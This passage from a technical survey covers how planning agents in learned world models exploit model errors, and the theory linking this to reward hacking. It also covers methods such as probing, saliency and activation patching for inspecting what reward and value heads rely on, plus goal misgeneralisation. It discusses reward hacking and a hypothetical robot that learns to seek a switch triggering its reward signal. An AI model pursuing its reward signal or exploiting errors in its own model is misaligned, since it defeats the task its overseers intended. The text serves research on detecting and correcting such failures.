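They nevertheless found little sign of exploitation in a version built on Dreamer. The task was Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright by driving only one joint. They describe the differences between predicted and actual returns as "quite small" over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the short planning horizon and replanning at every step helped.

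This is good evidence that planning in a learned model doesn't have to produce a large gap. But the planner optimized its plans very little. It adjusted each of five sequences once, using 75 evaluations of the world model per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an older planner in the same comparison. The agent also scored only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the test provides little evidence about predictions in states with high rewards. And without random plans for comparison, a small gap doesn't rule out a model that underrates most plans and overrates the chosen ones.

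When Spieler and Behnke gave trained BMPC agents longer plans or more rounds of optimisation, performance fell in some tasks. They name an inaccurate model as a possible cause.

They also tried to prevent exploitation by subtracting a penalty from each plan's score wherever the agent's value heads disagree:

penalty = 0.01 × (average value) × (standard deviation of the values)

Adding this penalty to ordinary TD-MPC2 reduced its average score on eight humanoid tasks from 761 to 166. Almost all of the drop came from one task, reaching for a point, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The formula may be part of the cause. If all rewards in a task are ten times larger, the average and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the penalty grows a hundredfold while the returns it is meant to correct grow only tenfold. The reaching task had by far the highest scores of the eight. The same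 penalty did no harm on that task when Dream-MPC planned with a BMPC agent, perhaps because Dream-MPC's plans stay close to the policy's actions.

A penalty can shrink the gap between predicted and real returns while making the agent worse. An inspector who evaluates a penalty should therefore check the real return of the chosen plans as well as the gap.

### A preprint on Dreamer that needs care

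*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports a very large gap between the average reward in imagined rollouts and the average reward in recorded experience for the third-generation Dreamer. The task is AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. The figures come from the preprint's project page, where they are labelled as means over five training runs. The ratios in the last column are calculated from these figures.

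| Environment steps | Imagined reward | Recorded reward | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.392 | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.788 | 67 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 1.182 | 67 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 1.470 | 50 |

The abstract emphasises that the ratio reaches about 50 after 500,000 steps. In the table, it is already 50 after 100,000 steps and has the same value at the end. Only the absolute difference grows steadily, by a factor of 15. The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. The first recorded reward is 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between runs, so a shift of one standard deviation would change the ratio to 33 or 100.

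Part of the difference between imagined and recorded rewards could also reflect a change of policy, because the imagined rewards come from the current actor, while the recorded experience includes the behaviour of earlier ones. According to the preprint, however, the agent's return in test episodes stayed below 0.05, which suggests that the imagined rewards were too high. Running the current actor from the same states in both the model and the maze would show whether they were.

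Khassanov also proposes an early warning based on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the latent state that Dreamer predicts is from the one it infers after seeing the observation. According to the preprint, the divergence collapses about 50,000 steps before exploitation, with a correlation of −0.91. The table doesn't support the claimed lead. If we interpolate linearly between its rows, the divergence falls below the proposed alarm level of 0.5 after about 150,000 steps, but the difference in reward passes 0.1, the level at which another of the preprint's remedies starts, just after 100,000. The strong correlation is also unsurprising, because both quantities change steadily during training.

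The preprint's combined remedy is supposed to shrink the difference about 14-fold, but the project page labels this result "model-predicted" and says that empirical validation is still under way. The preprint as a whole gives a reason to run the test on Dreamer in mazes like this one, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of the size of the problem.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

In all of these cases, researchers looked at one agent in one model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) asks whether any model with errors can be safe from exploitation. Its definition concerns the ranking of policies. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π from the start of an episode. A model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

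J(π) > J(π′) in the environment, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model

The reward function is the same on both sides, and only the transitions differ. The faulty corridor model would be an example if it had a false passage from cell 1 to the coin instead of a false reward at the wall. From cell 2, it would still rank "always left" above "always right", the reverse of their true order.

An error that raises every policy's predicted return equally isn't exploitable, however large, because it leaves the policies' ranking unchanged, but a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly tied policies.

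The paper proves that such reversals are almost impossible to avoid. To see why, suppose we can slightly change a policy's action probabilities in two states, A and B. The table shows how much the return changes when the probability of "right" increases by one percentage point.

| Change | Effect in the environment | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One point more in state A | +3 | +2 |
| One point more in state B | +1 | +2 |

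Both changes increase the return in the model and in the environment. But if the policy goes up by one point in A and down by two in B, the return changes by 3 − 2 = +1 in the environment and by 2 − 4 = −2 in the model. The policies before and after this combined change form a reversed pair.

The argument works whenever the relative importance of two changes differs between the model and the environment. Reversals can be avoided only if, for every policy, the direction of fastest improvement is the same in both. The paper shows that all policies then have the same ranking in the model and the environment. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in any small region of policies extends to all of them.

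The theorem therefore covers every set of policies that contains a region where all the action probabilities can vary a little in any combination. The exceptions are models that already rank all the policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same return. The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to the set of all policies with close to the best return, or to nearly deterministic policies.

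An optimiser may not find a reversed pair even if one exists, and finding it may do little harm. Suppose the corridor robot's model predicts that one step in ten fails and leaves the robot where it was, although real steps never fail. "Always right" is still the best policy in both the model and the environment. Any reversed pair must consist of two policies that sometimes step left, so a planner that finds the model's best policy will choose neither. The important quantity for an inspector is the real return the agent loses by using the policy the model ranks highest instead of the best one, and the theorem puts no lower limit on that loss.

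### How this relates to reward hacking

The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for *reward hacking*, in which an agent does well on a stand-in for the intended reward but badly on the intended reward. In their version, the transitions stay fixed and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that hacking is also unavoidable in sets of policies that contain a small region. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives that result as a special case of its own theorem, since in both problems two ways of assigning returns to policies disagree.

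The problems for rewards and transitions differ when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under a mild condition that the newer paper corrects, there is always a second reward function that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by treating two of them as equal. There is no such guarantee for transitions. The newer paper constructs a two-state task with three policies in which every possible model gives the same ranking, so no model differs in this harmless way.

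The paper also shows that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. For any reversed pair, one can construct a reward function for the real environment that ranks the wrong policy higher, by rewarding each state and action according to how much more often that policy visits it than the other policy does. The reverse doesn't hold, because if reward depends only on the action and every policy in question ignores the state, errors in the transitions can't change any return.

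In a world-model agent, the reward head is a learned approximation of the real reward, so exploiting its errors is a form of reward hacking. Exploiting errors in the predicted latent states is model exploitation, and the same agent can do both.

### How far ahead a model can safely plan

Most reversals are too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable only if, for some pair of policies, one policy's expected return is higher by more than ε in the environment and the other's is higher by more than ε in the model. ε-exploitability is avoidable if the discount factor is low enough for the size of the model's errors.

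The *effective horizon* is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is also the return from a reward of 1 at every step forever. The transition error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, no pair exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε ÷ δ)] ÷ 2

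With a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to

H = 1 + 1 ÷ √δ

so a transition error of 0.01 permits an effective horizon of 11, or a discount of about 0.91.

A two-state example shows where the limit comes from. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives nothing and can't be left. In the environment, action A always stays in the rewarding state, while action B moves to the other state 1% of the time. The model swaps the two actions. With an effective horizon of 11, staying for good is worth 11, and a 1% risk at each step lowers that to 10. Always choosing A is therefore worth exactly 1 more than always choosing B in the environment, and exactly 1 less in the model. At a longer horizon both differences exceed 1, so the formula can't be improved without further assumptions.

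| Transition error δ | Longest safe effective horizon | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 0.000009 | 333 | 0.997 |

The last row uses the discount of Dreamer and Atari MuZero. With a tolerance of 1, the formula applies to them only if the model's worst transition error is below about one in 110,000. Short rollouts don't remove this requirement. Dreamer imagines only 16 steps at a time, but its critic adds its estimate of the rewards after those steps, so the effective horizon is still 333.

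Learned models are unlikely to meet that standard, yet agents like Dreamer work. The formula covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, and most models are far from it. In one of the paper's examples, with a discount of 0.9 and a transition error of 0.81, the theorem's upper limit on reversals is 8.79, while the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In another example, the limit was 8.52 and the largest reversal was 4.35.

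The formula is also hard to apply to a real agent. It assumes a finite number of states, but latent states are usually continuous vectors. Also, δ is the error of the worst transition, which an inspector can't find by sampling. The model with the false passage to the coin is wrong about only one transition, but that gives it a δ of 1 and, at a tolerance of 1, a safe effective horizon of only 2. The formula is more useful as a rule about proportions. When δ is small, making the effective horizon ten times longer requires a δ about a hundred times smaller.

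### Separating reward errors from transition errors

If a chosen plan earns less than predicted, the inspector will want to know whether the model imagined the wrong states or the heads misjudged the right ones. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give a bound with a separate term for each. For environments without randomness, they prove that

|real return − predicted return| ≤ e_r ÷ (1 − γ) + C × e_d

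Here e_r is the largest error of the learned reward at any single step, e_d is the largest error in the predicted next state, and

C = γL_r(1 + L_π) ÷ [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

The three L's limit how sharply an output can change when its input changes slightly. L_f applies to the next state, L_r to the reward and L_π to the policy's action.

Suppose γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5, and L_r and L_π are both 1. A reward error of 0.01 can change the return by at most 0.1, while a next-state error of 0.01 can change it by up to 1.8. The state error has a larger effect because it alters the next action and the next state, and every later reward depends on them.

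The bound applies only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1, meaning that small differences between states fade quickly. Many ordinary environments don't satisfy this. A robot that starts one centimetre too far to the left usually stays one centimetre off, which gives an L_f of 1. With a discount of 0.997, the condition would then require a policy that hardly reacts to what it observes.

The inequality held in all 525 simulated configurations that Timor and colleagues checked, but it was usually very loose. At the median, it allowed an error about 65 times larger than the real one. An inspector can use it to reason about which errors grow, but not to estimate the gap for a particular plan.

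To find the source of a particular plan's gap, the inspector can compare the heads' outputs on imagined and encoded real states, as in the plots of unrolled values. Continuing the earlier example:

| Plans | Heads on imagined states | Heads on real states | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the planner | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Random | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The heads overrate both kinds of plan by 1. The remaining 4 of the chosen plans' gap comes from imagined states that the real agent didn't reach, so the planner is exploiting errors in the predicted transitions. If the middle column had contained 12 and 5, the planner would have been exploiting errors in the heads.

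Timor and colleagues also prove that when a policy learns from imagined rollouts, averaging over more of them reduces the effect of random reward errors but not of systematic ones. Averaging has the same limit in MuZero's search. Errors in a trained reward head are mostly systematic. The head gives the same latent state the same wrong reward every time, so an actor receives the false reward whenever it returns to that state.

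### Repairing the model

The most direct way to fix a prediction error is to carry out the plan that exploits it and train on what happens in the environment. Agents that keep learning from real experience correct many of their errors this way, but it isn't always practical or safe. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose asking people instead. A person picks the more realistic of two imagined rollouts, and the model is trained to give that one a higher probability.

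If ℓ(A) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the states in rollout A, given its actions, the method takes the chance that a person prefers A to B to be

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

and adjusts the model to fit the recorded preferences. The wording of the question is important. Suppose one imagined robot reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. Someone asked which robot did better at the task might choose the first, and training on that answer could reinforce the error. Someone asked which rollout is more realistic would choose the second.

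Preferences carry little information about a complicated model. When learning small puzzle games from scratch, the method needed around a million comparisons to match or beat ordinary training on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and concentrates on states where the models in an ensemble disagree.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes of four sizes, with 1,600 comparisons per size. The figures are the range of average accuracy across the sizes.

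| Model | Transitions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Before repair | 84–88% |
| Comparisons from randomly chosen states | 90–93% |
| RENEW | 94–97% |

In the box-pushing game *Sokoban*, comparisons from randomly chosen states made a trained model worse, while RENEW improved it. But the answers came from a program that knew the true transitions, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people, who make mistakes and may miss subtle errors.

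RENEW also relies on its ensemble to choose states, so it would tend to miss an error that all its models share. Berger and colleagues found that, in Dreamer's type of model, disagreement can stay low while a rollout departs from reality. Choosing comparisons by the disagreement along whole rollouts would therefore also miss some errors.

Higher accuracy makes exploitation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A 20×20 maze with four actions per cell has 1,600 transitions, so a model that is 95% accurate still gets about 80 of them wrong. If one of those errors lets the agent pass through a wall near the exit, a planner may find it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, not the returns of plans made with it. To check whether a repair worked, an inspector should have the planner choose new plans in the repaired model and rerun the chosen-versus-random test,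 because the planner may no longer choose the plans that exploited the old errors.

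## Finding which features drive a head's output

A head can predict accurately while relying on the wrong feature. In every picture the corridor robot has seen, the coin lies in cell 5, against the end wall. One reward head might output 1 when the next step reaches the coin, and another when it reaches the last cell before the wall. Their outputs on the robot's recordings are identical, so measuring their errors won't show which feature either one uses. To find out, the inspector has to separate the coin from the wall, either in the picture or in the latent state.

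Researchers have four methods for this.

| Method | Input | Output | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the observation | an original picture and an edited one | the change in the head's output | an edit of the same size to something irrelevant |
| Attribution | one picture and the gradient of the head's output | a map of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive | alter the highlighted pixels, then the same number of other pixels |
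| Probing | latent states, each labelled with a feature | how accurately the latent state predicts the feature | the same probe on raw pixels, an untrained network and shuffled labels |
| Changing the latent state | a latent state and a replacement for part of it | the change in the head's output, at once and over later steps | a random change of the same size |

Attribution and probing do not change the head's input, so they are more useful for choosing which edits to try than for proving what the head uses.

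### Editing the observation

Suppose the robot stands in cell 4 and the discount is 0.9. With the original picture, the predicted reward for a step right and the value of always stepping right are both 1. The table shows how much each output changes after an edit, for heads that depend only on the coin and heads that depend only on the wall.

| Edit | Coin heads: reward | Coin heads: value | Wall heads: reward | Wall heads: value |
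|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin to cell 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the wall one cell to the right | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Move both one cell to the right | −1 | −0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Repaint a coin-sized patch of floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving both objects together can't distinguish the reward and value heads. Edited images are also unlike the training data, and any oddity in them might disturb a head's output. Repainting the floor, which should be irrelevant to the output, serves as the control. A change in output after another edit counts as evidence only if it is clearly larger than the change after repainting.

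The change in value also depends on the policy. With the coin in cell 1, a robot that keeps stepping right never reaches it, so the value falls by 1. If the robot turned round and walked to the coin, the true value would be 0.81, a fall of only 0.19. The inspector can still check whether the output changes when the coin is moved. In an agent with memory, such as Dreamer, the inspector has to edit all the recent frames, because the latent state may otherwise retain the coin's old position.

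In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) ran tests like these on a critic. Their agent learned *Crafter* with PPO, a standard method that trains an actor and a critic without a world model. The agent received the map as a list of symbols instead of pixels, so they could change only one item. For each edit, they recorded which version of the state should have the higher value, then counted how often the critic gave that version the higher value.

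| Feature | Expected result | States tested | Critic agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it | highest value with both present | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron, and the stone pickaxe needed to mine it | highest value with both present | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripe or unripe plant | higher value when ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water in view | adds most value when health and internal water are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
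| Inventory from early or late in the episode | lower value with the late inventory | 10,000 | 89.1% |

Naderi and colleagues conclude from the diamond test that the critic learned the rule for mining diamonds. The ordering alone doesn't prove this. A critic that added 1 for any diamond and 2 for any pickaxe would also give the highest value to the state with both. A stricter test asks whether the diamond adds more value when the pickaxe is there:

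[V(both) − V(pickaxe only)] − [V(diamond only) − V(neither)] > 0

For the simple adding critic, this difference is zero. The inventory result does make such a critic less likely, because extra items usually lowered the value. What replaces the diamond also matters. Naderi and colleagues used stone, which they point out isn't neutral, since the agent can mine it too.

*Crafter* rewards each achievement only once and the agent has no memory, so a full inventory is the agent's best sign that few rewards remain. The critic relied on this sign so heavily that it hid the effects of other features. For example, when stone was in view, the critic usually predicted a lower value if the agent held the wood pickaxe needed to mine it.

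The critic's low values also matched the agent's odd habit of walking into lava, which it did in 69% of episodes. The critic's value was negative in 72% of the states just before. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health it loses, while lava ends the episode without a penalty. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared. Each version was trained only once, so the percentages could differ for another agent.

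### Attributing the output to pixels

An inspector who doesn't know which edits to try can start from the gradient. For an image with pixels xᵢ and a predicted reward R, the *saliency* of each pixel is the size of

∂R/∂xᵢ

which measures how fast the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. An *occlusion map* serves the same purpose by blurring one region at a time and recording the change in the output.

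In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied such methods to learned rewards, to their knowledge for the first time. Their reward functions were separate networks trained on the true rewards, not heads attached to a world model. In one environment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block in a small grid. The network received the images from before and after each step. Calculating the reward correctly requires the earlier image, because the agent covers the goal once it arrives, but the gradients were almost all in the later one.

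Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a different rule, to output 0 if a goal is visible after the step and 1 if none is. They confirmed this with hand-made images. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached it. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0 even if the agent had just reached one of the two, and with many goals it was strongly negative. The wrong rule had fitted the training data because the agent covers the only goal when it reaches it.

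In the Atari game *Breakout*, the predicted reward depended mostly on the ball, but in *Seaquest* it depended mostly on the score display. The *Seaquest* display changes in the same frame as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in those pixels. The *Breakout* display changes one step too late to be useful. Reward heads in Atari agents could learn the same shortcut, and an inspector can check for it by covering the score.

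A head that uses the wrong feature may still train a good policy. The network with the false goal rule gave wrong rewards in a grid with two goals, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In *Seaquest*, removing the score made the predicted rewards much noisier, but a policy trained on them still averaged 540 points, against 712 with the score visible. Removing the score lowered the average of a policy trained on the true reward even more, from 1,746 to 934. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency highlights many changes in output that don't affect behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) extended the approach from single altered inputs to whole trajectories.

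Gradients can also miss a decisive feature. Suppose a head computes a score x from the picture and converts it into a probability of reward, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). The slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. So when the robot is one step from the coin and the output is almost 1, the coin's pixels have almost no saliency, even though deleting the coin would reduce the output to 0. *Integrated gradients* reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank picture to the real one, but Michaud and colleagues found that the method worked poorly on their reward networks.

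Other tests support treating these maps as hypotheses. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents and found that many of their explanations were unfalsifiable. It also used altered Atari games to test three kinds of map, and recommended them only for exploration. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for the reward models used to train chatbots, a simple linear attribution failed to predict which components mattered when researchers intervened on them.

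Software now makes attribution easy for agents with several heads. In *TDHook*, Poupart (2025) computed separate maps for the policy and value heads of an AlphaZero-style chess network. In a position where Black could force mate in two, the predicted chance of winning depended strongly on the attacking pieces and on a white queen that Black could capture. This result is plausible, but it comes from a single position, and Poupart describes the maps' predictive power as limited.

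### Probing the latent state

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear regression, trained to predict a known feature from frozen latent states. Researchers usually report its accuracy as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND using 10,000 frames each from *Breakout* and *Pong*. The table gives the R² of the best linear probe in *Breakout*.

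| Feature | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Probes on an untrained network scored about −1.2, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5. The ball results therefore reflect something the models learned, but the paddle and score results don't, because probes on the raw pixels do just as well. In *Pong*, which has a simpler screen, R² for the ball was 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

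None of Zhang's results are about reward. The closest quantity is the on-screen score, but the reward is the change in that score. Zhang didn't measure the rewards that IRIS predicts or the output of DIAMOND's separate reward network.

Even a perfect probe can't show whether a head uses the feature, and neither can a decoded picture. In the corridor example, the inspector couldn't train a probe to tell the coin from the wall using the robot's own recordings, because the distance to one always determines the distance to the other. The inspector would need pictures in which the two distances vary independently.

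Probe results also depend on which part of the latent state the probe reads. Dreamer's latent state has a *recurrent* part, which carries information from step to step, and a part that the model samples from a set of probabilities. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, could reliably recover the tested variable from those probabilities, but not from the sample or the recurrent part. Dreamer's heads receive the sample and the recurrent part, not the probabilities, so a successful probe of the probabilities doesn't guarantee that the heads have access to the variable. The failed probes don't rule out that access either, since the heads are larger networks that read both parts together.

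Probes can reveal errors in a world model even when its reward head is accurate. Vakalis unrolled TD-MPC2 models of five sizes on a simulated cheetah running task, then used probes to check whether physical variables changed as they did in the environment. Reward error stayed between 0.03 and 0.09 at every size, but the agents' returns fell as the errors in the physical variables grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The largest model had nearly the lowest reward error but the worst errors in the physical variables, and its return collapsed. The correlation comes from five related models on one task, so it is only a warning sign.

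### Changing or swapping latent states

To find out whether a head uses a feature, the inspector can change that feature inside the latent state and record the head's output. The arithmetic is easiest for a linear head with weights w and latent state z. If d is the direction that a probe associates with the coin, moving the latent state a distance α along d gives

new output − old output = α(w · d)

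If w · d is zero, the latent state contains the coin's position, but the position doesn't affect the head's output. Real heads have several layers, so the inspector has to run them on the altered state to measure the effect instead of calculating it directly from the weights.

*Activation patching* avoids having to choose a direction. The inspector replaces one part of a latent state, such as Dreamer's recurrent part, with the same part of another latent state, and checks how much of the difference between the head's two outputs that part accounts for. Replacing the whole state would be pointless for studying the head's immediate output, because the head would give the same output as it does for the other state.

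Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, provide software for this called WorldModelLens. It has explicit places for a reward head, a continuation head, an actor and a critic, and it comes with adapters for Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and IRIS, though not for MuZero. It scores a patch by its recovery rate:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose a coin-driven value head outputs 1 for the clean picture and 0 after the coin moves to cell 1. If patching one part of the latent state raises the output to 0.80, that part has a recovery rate of 80%. For a wall-driven head, the clean and corrupted outputs are equal, which shows that the coin has no effect but leaves the recovery rate undefined. WorldModelLens limits the rate to between 0 and 1, so a patched output of 1.4 appears as full recovery, and a patch that moves the output the wrong way appears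 as no recovery. An inspector should therefore keep the raw outputs too.

The tool is at an early stage. Its connections add about 12% to each step's running time when idle, and recording every activation takes nearly seven times as long as running the model alone. Challagundla and colleagues fully demonstrate the tool only on I-JEPA, an image model with no reward or value head.

Published intervention studies mostly measure changes in predicted images or behaviour. Zhang moved the latent states of IRIS along the probe directions and found that larger moves changed the predicted next frame more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang infers that the model uses the probed features, but reports no comparison with random directions. A larger move in almost any direction would probably change the prediction more. The measure also records only the amount of change, not whether the predicted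 ball moved the right way.

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced internal activations in three world models, including DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, with those computed from the real observation. This improved the predicted images over the next eight steps in all nine combinations of model and task. Random edits of the same size had little effect in the cases they compared. Edits learned from examples were less reliable than the replacements. Of 90 combinations, 25 helped on the episodes used to choose settings but did harm on new ones.

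In DreamerV3, most of the edit's later effect passed through the recurrent part. Restoring the sampled part one step after the edit left most of the effect in place, while restoring the recurrent part removed it. An inspector should record Dreamer's reward and value outputs for several steps after a patch, because a change may reach them only through the recurrent part. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard that could also be used in head experiments. A single change to the hidden state counts as a success only if the model shows the intended difference for the next 12 steps, leaves other features unchanged and stays physically plausible.

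In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) instead intervened on the network's weights and searched for *circuits*, small sets of connections that are enough for a behaviour. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full task performance, and edits guided by them changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. These results concern how the agent stores and acts on memories, so they don't show which features its reward head or critic uses.

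### Tests on the heads of world-model agents

Very few studies test what drives the outputs of the reward and value heads in agents like MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2. No published study appears to have edited these agents' observations or latent states and tabulated how predicted reward and value changed. The direct tests on *Crafter*, the goal grid and chess all used networks that were not part of such agents.

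Two studies come closer, though neither identifies features. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Dreamer agents learned one task after another while keeping all their old recordings. Their behaviour on the old tasks collapsed, but the reward head still distinguished rewards about as well as before. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy heads and planned with the frozen model alone. Performance held up where the model's latent predictions were accurate, but dropped sharply in two simple control tasks with image input, where the predictions were poor. The paper concludes that the heads had been compensating for the model's errors. If so, a head may use different features on unrolled states than on encoded ones, and an inspector should test it on both.

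The missing experiment would need little new tooling. Yao and colleagues already produce edited and unedited rollouts with the same actions and random noise, and DreamerV3 already has reward and value heads. Recording both predictions along each pair of rollouts would add only two small network evaluations per step.

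## Judging whether the heads show what the agent is aiming at

Suppose an inspector moves the coin and the wall separately and finds that the corridor robot's reward head responds only to the coin. The inspector now knows what the head predicts, but not where the robot will go, because another part of the program may control that. An agent's *target* (as distinct from a head's training target) is the outcome that its choices tend to bring about, even when that outcome differs from what earned reward in training. Researchers disagree about how much the heads reveal about an agent's target, partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind.

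### Planners that rank futures by their heads

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say an agent plans towards *internally represented goals* if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, which samples action sequences, predicts where each one leads and adds up the reward head's predicted rewards. PlaNet has no value head, so the reward head alone ranks the sequences. If the head has learned robust representations of certain outcomes, they count those outcomes as PlaNet's goals. They add that it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

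They use the same kind of agent to distinguish two ways of failing in a new environment: *capability misgeneralisation*, where the agent acts incompetently, and *goal misgeneralisation*, where it competently brings about the wrong outcome. A better world model should reduce failures of competence, but it can make the agent's behaviour worse if the reward head has a systematic bias.

Suppose the robot stands at a junction with the coin on the left and the end wall on the right, and its reward head wrongly outputs 1 for the wall. If its world model confuses the two turns 40% of the time, the robot finds the coin by mistake in 40% of episodes. If more training cuts the confusion to 5%, the robot finds the coin in 5% of episodes, so making the world model more accurate has reduced the real return to an eighth of what it was.

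In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of better dynamics. They trained world models for four simulated control tasks, fitted a reward head to each and froze the heads. They then changed how the environments responded to actions, in two ways per task, and let only the dynamics part of each model keep learning. After 500 episodes, the dynamics prediction error had fallen by 83% on average. Planning improved under all eight changes, and the mean best score rose from 0.27 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some examples, the old model ranked the worse of two plans higher, and the updated model reversed the order using the same reward head.

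These reward heads had learned the true task score, so the experiment supports only the favourable half of the argument by Ngo and colleagues. Testing the other half would require repeating the procedure with a deliberately biased head. The true task score should then fall as the predictions improve.

### Policies that reward has shaped

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against assuming that a trained agent pursues reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Reinforcement learning needn't produce such an agent. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The robot may later discover that a button triggers the reward signal, but its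 training has never reinforced decisions made to get that signal.

Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, and replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, an agent that pursues red objects does as well in training as one that pursues the goal or the reward itself.

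A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy network directly from rewards without a world model. But in the original text, Turner had considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons applied to them too, though the design would affect what the agent came to pursue.

Suppose someone installs a switch in the corridor that triggers the reward signal without the coin. A reward head trained without examples of the switch being used will probably output 0 for it, so the robot walks past it to the coin. By Turner's definition this planner isn't a reward optimizer, even though it ranks every plan by predicted reward. If the robot bumps into the switch and training continues, the head learns to output 1 there and the robot starts to seek out the switch. The planner optimizes the head's output, and the real reward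 affects its choices only by correcting the head. Once training stops, the robot pursues whatever the head predicts high reward for.

People disagree about programs that combine search with learned networks. A comment on another Alignment Forum post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, describes agents like AlphaGo as a mixture in which the search maximises reward directly and the networks supply heuristics distilled from earlier searches.

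AlphaZero searches with the real rules of the game, so a large enough tree would reach the true end of every line of play, and mistakes in the value head would stop mattering. MuZero searches with a learned model, so its tree contains only imagined positions, however large it grows, and every score comes from a head. More search brings MuZero's choice closer to the best plan according to its own model, which may not be the best plan in the game.

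### Counting the whole procedure

One could also define what the agent is aiming at by everything that produces its choices, including errors and the limits of its search. The argument for this is that some agents change destination while their reward and value heads stay the same.

The corridor robot from earlier is in cell 1, and its only fault is that its value head outputs 1.2 there. When it plans two steps ahead, it stays by the wall, because staying scores 0.97 and heading to the coin scores 0.73. When it plans five steps ahead, ending in cell 1 scores 0.9⁵ × 1.2 = 0.71. The plan is now long enough to reach the coin, which scores 0.73, so the robot walks to it. An inspector relying on the reward head would have predicted that the robot goes to the coin in both cases.

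Taken without limits, this view makes "target" an empty word, because a robot stuck in a corner would count as aiming at the corner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to exclude such cases using behaviour alone. They compare two explanations of a recorded path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

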